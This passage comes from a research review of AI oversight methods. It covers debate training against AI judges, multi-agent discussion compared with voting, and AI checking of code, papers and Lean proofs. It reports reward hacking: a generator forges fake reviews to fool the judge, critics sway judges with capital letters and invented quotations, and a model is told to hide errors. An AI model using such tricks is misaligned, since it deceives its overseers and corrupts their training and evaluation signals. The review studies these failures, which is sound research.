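or about 45%, of the gap between RLAIF and training on true labels. This percentage is sensitive to small errors, because the whole gap is less than five points and the upper figure comes from one run. If that run had peaked one point higher, the share would be 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%.

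The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than RLAIF's. They acknowledge that this figure overstates the certainty, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

After the peak, accuracy with RLAIF fell as training continued, even though the judge's rewards kept rising. With debate, accuracy leveled off near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak scores, because the researchers needed an answer key to find the best point in each RLAIF run. A developer without one wouldn't know when to stop, and would probably end up with a model worse than the 72.6% suggests.

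Changes in the judge's reliability explain the difference. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well its verdicts match the truth, fell steadily during RLAIF but stayed stable for much longer during debate. Part of that delay may come from slower training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to a quarter, and used only about half of each batch to train the generator to write solutions. This might postpone reward hacking, but it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

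### What the generator and critic learned

Under RLAIF, the generator learned to write fake comments attributed to the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds nine letters in order to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top letter. The eighth letter has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the rest. The generator reasoned that any of the first seven letters might be left, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that the ninth would come next. The correct answer is 704, because the ninth letter could already be finished or could arrive at any point in the afternoon. After its solution, the generator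 added made-up reviews, including one in which the critic "can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the answer.

Such tricks work on many problems, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular problem. This may explain why rewards from the AI judge rose almost as much on held-out problems as on training problems, while the gap between the two sets was much larger for rewards from the answer key. A model could also learn to use a trick everywhere after being rewarded for it on only a few problems.

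With debate, the generator still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty, but the imitation reviews did not become dominant. In one debate, the generator's solution relied on a quantity reaching a certain minimum. The critic objected in fewer than 100 words that an equation required to have three positive solutions would then have only one. The judge checked this and correctly rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge dismissed it.

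The critic's instructions made little difference in the end. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. Under both, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. It learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems.

Kenton and colleagues also tried simpler remedies for reward hacking. Having the judge choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the generator write numbered steps lowered its accuracy. In preliminary tests, debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than RLAIF. In Arcadia Alignment's selection experiment, by contrast, a critic that only followed a prompt worked about as well as one selected for winning. But that experiment only selected among the generator's ordinary outputs, whereas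 a generator trained over many steps can learn new ways around a fixed critic.

### Weaker judges and longer debates

In a second set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Reward hacking came sooner with this weaker judge, but a critique slowed it, and a rebuttal from the generator slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the solutions were nearly as accurate as with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

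For the normal judge, preliminary tests found no benefit from a rebuttal, much as Elasky and colleagues had found without training.

The rebuttal did not make the debates more honest. Critics facing the weakened judge often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator responded with accusations and text in capital letters. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics with a rebuttal than without one.

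A further test suggests that the judge limits how much the critic can contribute. The researchers kept the generator fixed and trained only the critic, this time using true labels. The critic learned to label solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for correct labels, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from.

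### Models told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could correct a model that starts out trying to deceive. They told the generator to hide a subtle error in each solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it did so, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Its accuracy started much lower than that of a generator with normal instructions but eventually reached a similar peak. The generator had learned to ignore these instructions, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

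This also happened without a critic, so it isn't specific to debate. As before, debate's advantage was a higher peak and a judge that stayed reliable for longer.

The researchers also prompted the critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors or the judge from believing them, yet the generator's peak accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues call a prompt a mild test because a model can easily learn to disregard it. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be much harder to correct.

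### Why the critic needs a word limit

These results all depend on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing it for going over. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored long arguments. The accuracy of the solutions then collapsed, as one would expect when correct and wrong solutions both lose.

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the generator must prepare for any possible attack. Kenton and colleagues see some value in this because a solution must be very convincing to win. But they also found that critics used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against the generator, even with a limit in place. They expect debate training to normally lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

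A 150-word limit may also be too short for a critic to explain a subtle error, so the critic may lose the debate even though the solution is wrong. The limit suits short competition problems better than long research reports or large programs.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Wells and colleagues emphasize that debate led to judge hacking, and Kenton and colleagues that it reduced reward hacking. The experiments were similar in outline but differed in several ways:

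| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and critic | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | MATH, which the generator could mostly solve already | Harder problems, with more left to learn |
| Limit on critiques | 768 tokens (words or parts of words) | 50 to 150 words |
| Last word | Critic | Critic, except in runs with a rebuttal |
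| Runs | One per method | Three for RLAIF, four for debate, one for true labels |
| Accuracy without a critic | Kept rising | Rose, then fell |
| Judge during debate training | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Stayed reliable for much longer |
| Accuracy with debate | Rose | Rose, then stayed near its peak |

Some of the disagreement is about which model exploits the judge. Kenton and colleagues' main result is that a critic stops the generator from exploiting it. Wells and colleagues had little chance of finding this, because their generator's accuracy kept rising even without a critic. Debate had little exploitation by the generator to prevent, so the critic's own exploitation of the judge was easier to see.

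Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the problems used. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of them, which they think is why Wells and colleagues made the task harder by limiting the length of its reasoning. That could explain why the solutions developed differently in the two experiments, but not why only one of the critics overwhelmed the judge.

The word limit is a better explanation for the critics. Without it, Kenton and colleagues' critic also overwhelmed the judge, and accuracy collapsed instead of rising. The judge's instructions may also have mattered, because Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule only on the final answer, which left less room for complaints about incomplete proofs. Llama 3.1 8B may also have been easier to sway. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

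Both experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers. On open-ended work, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from one that is only persuasive, and nobody has shown that debate training helps there. To study such tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful AI judge that is not used in training, in place of an answer key. But when Liu and colleagues trained models on AI feedback without debate, a trick that fooled the judge used in training also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure progress.

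## Group discussion among models without a judge

Many papers use the name "multi-agent debate" for a method with no judge and, usually, no assigned sides. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and vote. This method is only meant to produce a better answer, whereas judged debate is meant to help a weak judge supervise a stronger system.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, found that researchers had settled on a narrow design in which every model reads every other model's full answer from the previous round and a vote decides the result. According to the survey, researchers adopted this design by convention and did not systematically compare it with alternatives.

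### The first results

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, used several copies of one model. Each copy first answered alone. It then received the other copies' answers and was told to use them as additional information and give an updated answer. The researchers could repeat this step any number of times.

In one problem, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model correctly answered that there were 595 gems in total. The other misread how the amounts were related, tried some values and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, it accepted that there were 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds. It changed its answer to 560, then to 595 one round later.

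The main experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds, and tested each method on 100 problems of each kind:

| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One answer, then self-criticism | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Discussion | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Discussion beat the vote by a wide margin in arithmetic, but by only four problems in grade-school mathematics. It also raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 71.1%. Du and colleagues left the vote out of their factual tests because answers were hard to compare, although votes on a multiple-choice test like MMLU are easy to count.

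The group sometimes reached the right answer even when every copy of the model started with a wrong one. It also sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed that it was correct. The copies readily changed their answers to agree with one another, and prompts that made them less likely to do so led to longer discussions and better final answers.

### Spending the same computation on a vote

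If three copies of a model each answer and then revise once, the system makes six model calls, while a vote among the three first answers needs only three. Discussion could therefore score higher just because it uses more computation, and Du and colleagues do not report matching the number of calls. A fair control would take the most common of six separate answers.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and three models are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With six such answers and ties broken at random, the vote is right 83.7% of the time. A discussion that uses six model calls is worth running only if it is right more often than the six-answer vote. Real models often make the same mistakes, so both votes would be right less often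 in practice.

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared accuracy with cost for GPT-3.5 on seven question sets, three of them medical. No method did best on all seven. Medprompt, which uses worked examples and combines several separate answers without discussion, did best overall. On very hard science questions, a single model's best score was 33%, compared with 27% for Du's method.

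Those scores come from the best settings for each test, which a user facing new questions wouldn't know. The researchers therefore also chose each method's settings on some sets of questions and tested them on others. On the medical questions, Medprompt and a vote among separate answers scored highest. On the other questions, Du's method did worse than a single model. Smit and colleagues also found that adjusting how readily the models agreed could make discussion score higher than every other method they tested, so they think discussion may be hard to tune rather than inherently worse.

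Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, compared a broader set of five discussion methods, some of which used a judge. They tested them on nine benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming, using GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two versions of Llama 3.1. Each discussion used about six model calls.

The simplest baseline was a single model told to think step by step. None of the five methods beat it by a statistically significant margin in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. A vote among several step-by-step answers did even better in most cases where it could be used, including when the number of model calls was comparable. Voting doesn't work for programming, because two correct programs are rarely identical. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o mini.

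| Test | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Vote among step-by-step answers | Du's discussion method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.3% | 80.7% | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 91.1% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 94.9% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 72.9% | 74.0% | 75.4% |

Discussion beats the direct answer in every row, which helps explain the early enthusiasm. With GPT-4o mini, the five methods outperformed direct answers in 34 of 45 comparisons. According to the paper's text, Du's method did worse than step-by-step answers on all nine benchmarks with this model, but in the paper's figures it scored higher on both mathematics tests. On competition mathematics it also beat the vote, but by only 1.4 points.

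Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured what discussion adds by counting the votes of five copies before and after it. They averaged the results over seven benchmarks:

| Model | One answer | Best discussion | Vote without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote, which was the control, used five calls and scored higher than the best discussions, which used fifteen. For Qwen, however, the whole difference comes from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and discussion scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and discussion 73.4%. For Llama, the vote scored higher than discussion on six of the seven benchmarks.

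More rounds of discussion usually lowered the average scores. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best discussion scored almost the same on the two benchmarks tested. When the copies had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, discussion scored slightly higher than the vote on medical questions (84.2% versus 82.4%) but not on grade-school mathematics.

### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

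Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model that resembles drawing balls from an urn. Each ball in a language model's urn represents an answer, and the probability of giving an answer equals its share of the balls. When the language model receives the group's answers, it adds one matching ball to its urn for each answer.

Take three models whose urns each hold seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. Each model is right 70% of the time. After the first round, each reads all three answers, including its own. On average, 2.1 of these are right and 0.9 are wrong, so the expected share of right balls is

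(7 + 2.1) / (10 + 3) = 9.1 / 13 = 70%.

A lucky first round raises the share to 10/13, or 77%, and an unlucky one lowers it to 7/13, or 54%, but the average stays at 70%. This process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current one. In this model, discussion does not change any participant's expected accuracy, and the gain comes from the vote.

Discussion can also make the vote less accurate, because models that have read the same answers are more likely to be wrong at the same time. In the example, the vote is right 78.4% of the time before discussion and 78.0% after one round. If the models came to always agree while each was still right 70% of the time, the vote would also be right only 70% of the time.

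The theorem requires a model's peers to be, on average, as likely to be right as the model itself, which holds for copies of one model that all read each other's responses. It also assumes that the models only count answers. A model that checks the reasoning might recognise one correct solution among four wrong ones, and counting can't explain why a group would deliberately move to an answer nobody had given. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends heavily on this assumption. Better evidence comes from the experiments, in which the five copies' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round.

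Choi and colleagues then tested whether discussion would help if models could no longer abandon correct answers. They used the answer key to freeze any answer that was correct, and Qwen2.5-7B's average rose to 82.9% after five rounds. A version that needs no answer key, in which models keep any answer that matches the majority, scored about 76%, which is better than ordinary discussion but slightly below the plain vote.

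### Mixing different models

Copies of one model share most of their errors, so one natural remedy is to mix different models. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT and Google's Bard discuss 20 grade-school mathematics problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and together they solved 17. On a problem about a download that had to restart, both models first gave wrong times, but ChatGPT found the right one after reading Bard's attempt. The test was small, however, and the pair solved only three more problems than ChatGPT alone.

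Zhang and colleagues tried a change that works with any discussion method, in which each participant uses a randomly chosen model from a varied set for each response. They report that this improved every method they tested. But voting also benefits from mixing models whose errors differ, so an improvement over discussion among copies of one model doesn't show that the discussion helped. Showing that would require a comparison with a vote among the same mix of models, using the same number of calls.

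The instructions given to models also affect how well discussion works. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that models told to reach consensus drop useful disagreements too early, while models told to win mislead each other. They instead asked models to cooperate by sending informative, truthful messages. On tasks such as finding errors, this worked better than earlier discussion methods across several pairs of different models. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found that cooperative discussion did better than versions with assigned opponents. Du's method beat single-model baselines on most of its tests, but those baselines gave only one answer and so used less computation.

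### Training models for discussion

Models normally learn to solve problems alone, which may be why they make poor use of other models' solutions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained this skill directly with a method called Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and an answer key marks each one right or wrong.
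2. The researchers select one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. They show the two in random order, so the model can't learn to prefer the first.
3. The model reads both and writes new solutions, which the key also marks.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions of both kinds.

The researchers compared the results with those of ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses only step 1. They tested groups of five copies on four sets of competition problems, with one round of discussion.

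| Model | Training | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

Discussion made almost no difference after ordinary training, as Choi and colleagues would predict, but it helped all three models after self-debate training, most clearly the two larger ones.

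This comparison doesn't use equal computation, because the vote takes five calls and the discussion ten. Liu and colleagues also report votes among 32 separate answers on three of the four sets. For the three self-debate models, these votes beat discussion in eight of the nine comparisons. On the 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for example, the self-debate version of Qwen3-8B scored 25.6% with five votes, 32.2% after discussion and 34.4% with 32 votes. The fair control would be a vote among ten answers. It would probably score between the five-vote and 32-vote results, but these results can't show whether it would match discussion.

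To explain how training could help, Liu and colleagues extend Choi's urn model. Besides counting answers, a model now adds weight to the answers it finds convincing. If this private critique favors the right answer more than the model's current belief does, expected accuracy rises in each round by

δ / (*S* + *C*),

where δ is the critique's advantage, *S* is the weight of everything already in the urn and *C* is the weight added in the round. With δ = 0.5, *S* = 10 and *C* = 5, accuracy rises by 3.3 percentage points in the first round. By the tenth round, *S* has grown to 55 and the gain is only 0.8 points.

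Meanwhile, the models read increasingly similar material, and their answers become more alike. By the formula used earlier for panels of judges, five answers with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.8 independent votes, but only 1.5 at a correlation of 0.6. Gains in individual accuracy shrink while voting adds less, so the group's accuracy can peak early and then fall. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern on three of their four sets of problems.

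Another approach is to train one model on the group's conclusions, so that users don't have to run a discussion each time. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model mainly for matching the answer that a group agreed on, without any answer key. The researchers first had to change the discussion prompt because models often switched from correct answers to their peers' wrong ones. Smaller models did this at an average rate above 28%.

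After training, six models gained an average of 8.9 points on a hard set of grade-school problems. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 71.8% to 78.9%, slightly above the 77.3% that a group of three had reached. But the study compared the trained models only with the untrained model and ordinary discussion. Training on answers chosen by a vote, without discussion, might have worked equally well.

### A case where discussion helped

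*From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) applied discussion to optimization modelling, which means turning a practical problem into equations a program can solve. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a mathematical description and a program, then ran the program to get a result such as the lowest possible cost. If the results differed or a program failed, each model read both solutions and revised its own, for up to three rounds.

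In one problem, the models had to find the cheapest mix of two paints sold in cans. DeepSeek-V3 allowed fractions of a can and got $68.06, while GPT-4o required whole cans and got $78.00. After reading each other's work, they swapped positions. In the second round they swapped back, and in the third they agreed on whole cans, the correct reading.

The full system averaged 84.6% across eight sets of problems, compared with 63.9% for GPT-4o alone and 67.9% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. Much of that gain came from other parts of the system, which could repair failed programs and look up solutions to similar problems. According to the paper, the first round of discussion raised accuracy on one set of complex problems from 54.1% to 79.3%. But GPT-4o alone also scored 54.1% on that set, and with stored solutions it reached 79.3% before any discussion.

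A comparison on the hardest problem set better isolates the effect of discussion. With stored solutions, GPT-4o scored 32% and DeepSeek-V3 63%, and the full system with discussion reached 70%. When an AI judge instead chose between the two models' first solutions, accuracy was 52% or 59%, depending on the judge. On 34% of the problems, both first solutions were wrong, so a judge could not choose a correct one, but discussion led to a correct answer on about a quarter of these.

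The baselines did not use the same amount of computation as discussion. The judges chose between two finished solutions, while discussion allowed up to three more rounds of writing and running programs. The main comparisons lack a control in which both models use those extra calls for new attempts and the most common result is chosen. Some of those attempts might also have solved problems that both models first got wrong.

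## AI checks on AI-made code, papers and proofs

Unlike the experiments so far, real work usually has no answer key, so someone has to decide afterwards whether the checker was right. Any measurement of the checker is only as reliable as that decision. The programmer who receives the comments usually decides for code, and specialists decide for research papers and proofs, though a computer program can check some proofs mechanically.

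### Comments on code

Programmers propose changes to a shared program through pull requests, which others can comment on before someone accepts them. AI agents now write many pull requests and review them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the 39,122 review comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting, so these records don't show how much of it went unread.

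AI reviewers haven't eliminated human review work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. It also cites evidence that people often steer the agent instead of reviewing its code independently.

Researchers can measure an AI reviewer by counting how often programmers act on its comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of 54,713 comments by the coding agents Copilot, Cursor and Codex, cites earlier work in which about 60% to 70% of comments by language models stayed unresolved. Some of these were probably false alarms, but others may have been correct warnings that the programmer misunderstood or had no time for.

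Acceptance is a weak measure because it leaves out what the reviewer missed and counts all comments equally. Suppose a change contains five bugs. One AI reviewer leaves ten comments, and the programmer acts on six of them, five about formatting and one about a bug. Another leaves four comments, and the programmer acts on two, both about bugs. The first reviewer has the higher acceptance rate (60% against 50%), but the second found twice as many bugs. The example is plausible, since *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites a finding that reviews of agents' pull requests focus more on style than on deeper concerns.

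The programmer also has only the information available at the time, and may believe a false claim or dismiss a true one. Defects that appear later, when the program fails, don't depend on how convincing the comment was. Counting them takes months and leaves out bugs in rarely run code, but it can reveal what both the reviewer and the programmer missed.

Whether a project accepts the whole pull request is no better as a measure. According to research cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, and AI and other automated reviewers comment more often on the agents' pull requests. These differences don't show that the automated reviewers caught bad code. In one sample of rejected agent pull requests, the main reasons were that reviewers had abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they failed automatic builds or tests. Studies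 of the same large collection of pull requests have reached opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they included.

### Research papers

The October 2025 Agents4Science conference required AI agents to be the main authors of its papers. The organisers describe the review process in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). Three AI reviewers assessed each of the 253 complete submissions, and a human expert then assessed each of the 79 with the highest scores. The experts could catch weak papers that the AI reviewers had rated highly, but they did not assess the other 174, so they could not tell how many good papers the AI reviewers had marked down.

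*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), whose authors submitted a paper to the conference, says the reviewers were based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The organisers gave the models sample reviews from an established machine-learning conference. Such examples can teach a model what human reviews look like without making it better at finding errors.

Researchers can test for that skill by planting a flaw in a sound paper and seeing whether the review changes. They know where the flaw is, so they don't need an expert to judge whether the reviewer was right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) cites a 2025 study of this general kind, *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, whose title states its main result. Planted flaws may differ from the mistakes AI authors make on their own, a problem that also affected the tests of CriticGPT. In published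 papers, AI checkers have found errors that experts confirmed, but *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) notes that their precision was low, meaning many of the reported errors weren't real.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results, because Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review overloaded and inconsistent. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both studies for making no substantial progress on the questions.

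Both studies could have passed a check that the code ran and the experiments finished, because engineering was the part the agents did well. The authors were unusually well placed to see what was missing, but they may also have been harder on approaches that differed from their own. Two studies are too few to estimate how often AI-run research fails.

### Proofs checked by models

In research mathematics, a small number of specialists usually judge whether a proof is correct. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own unpublished research. OpenAI attempted them with an internal model and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Experts later judged about five of its solutions correct, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026).

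*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that follows several lines of investigation at once and requires the work to go through cycles of review. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the FrontierMath test, ran the system on the test's hardest level without letting the developers see the problems. It solved 23 of 48 (48%), while the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. The system also had extra tools and parallel attempts, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the reviewing contributed. Because the test scored final answers, it didn't establish whether the review cycles had removed errors from the reasoning.

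The answer key for the FrontierMath test was unreliable. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then found errors in 42%, and Epoch revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The human reviewers' figure includes errors that weren't fatal, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the AI-assisted review was right that the test had serious faults.

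*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* presents OSVerify, a tool that looks for possible errors in a proof and then checks whether each one is real:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts, and usually splits those again.
2. It examines the whole proof and each part, and lists possible errors.
3. A second model, the validator, reads the proof and one alleged error. It decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial, and repeats this 16 times.
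4. OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of those verdicts call any single error substantial.

The researchers compared this with asking a model 16 times whether the whole proof was correct. They used an older model, gpt-oss-120b, so that the problems would be too hard for it to handle reliably. The table shows the share of wrong proofs each method rejected when its cut-off was set to reject at most 5% of correct ones.

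| Test | Wrong and correct proofs | Vote on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On First Proof, the 5% limit allows one false rejection among the 35 correct proofs. The version without training would therefore pass 34 correct proofs and about 25 wrong ones, so only 58% of the proofs it passed would be correct. That share would be 47% with voting on the whole proof and 37% with no check. The results in the table are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same proofs they tested on.

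The experiment also bears on whether a criticism is easier to judge than the work it criticises, which the studies of critics left open. On First Proof, the model gave a bad item a higher error score than a good one 68% of the time when it judged whole proofs and 90% of the time when it judged specific alleged errors. Guessing would give 50%. Some invented errors are easy to dismiss, which may explain part of the difference.

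A smaller test ran the step-by-step checker from *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* on 21 research-level proofs that experts had labelled valid or invalid. The checker rejected all the invalid proofs and failed to verify three valid ones. However, the researchers gave the most deceptive proofs extra runs, and someone with a new proof wouldn't know whether it needed extra runs.

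OSVerify's developers have also used it with newer models on current research. It reported mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after corrections. The developers were testing their own tool, and a count of papers with confirmed mistakes doesn't show how many of its other reports were false.

One case shows how little repeated checking by similar models can add. Twelve rounds of AI review, with models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, found no error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. If each review had had an independent 50% chance of finding the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. So either the error was very hard for these models to find, or they all overlooked it for the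 same reason. Liu, who reports the case, is a co-author of the proof and helped develop some of these tools.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with claimed full or partial solutions to 372 mathematical problems. An unreleased model had produced them after attempting about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, which a computer can check. A company representative said about half were released without full verification.

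OpenAI withdrew three AI-made mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting some claims. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

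These 17 manuscripts can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody has checked all the others as carefully. The 11 preprints in which OSVerify found mistakes appear to come from this release, since Liu cites the same source for both. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

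The number of wrong proofs that get through also depends on how many attempts failed. If the model wrote wrong proofs for 3,700 of the 4,000 problems and an AI checker passed only 2% of them, 74 wrong proofs would get through, about a fifth of the 372 claimed results. This calculation leaves out the protection that Lean gives, and OpenAI hasn't said how many failed attempts looked like finished proofs. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

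In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one prominent result and getting the reply that the work was "a serious hallucination". When two models conflict like this, a reader needs an expert's ruling or a formal proof to tell which one is wrong.

### What a Lean check establishes

Lean checks a proof with a small, trusted program called a kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules. A confident tone or a fake review can influence the AI judges in earlier sections, but not the kernel. An accepted proof is therefore much stronger evidence than a model's verdict, but only for the statement as written in Lean. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for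 OpenAI's release.

A formal statement can be true without expressing the intended claim. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every number greater than 2 and less than 1 is equal to 7, because no such number exists. A mistaken definition deep inside a long project could cause a similar problem that is harder to notice.

The formal proof can also differ from the written one, so Lean can accept it even when the written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it produced a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it.

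Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One lemma in the paper controls a quantity using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean version needs five more, so its result is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound with a different argument.

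The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code proves the result, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The Lean proof may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a method or an intermediate result from the paper has to check the paper too.

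The model that writes a proof often also translates it into formal language. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says the model that found ten results in August 2026 also formalised them in Lean. Lean's kernel checks the proofs independently of the model, but the choice of formal statement still depends on the model, so any misunderstanding of the original problem could carry over into Lean.

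*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests formal statements before anyone tries to prove them. Numerical checks can expose a false equation by trying particular values, and vacuity checks look for assumptions that can never all hold. A semantic check compares the formal statement's meaning with the original. This check is needed because a true and meaningful statement of a different theorem would pass the other two. If a statement fails, an agent fixes simple problems such as a wrong sign and sends the rest to a person.
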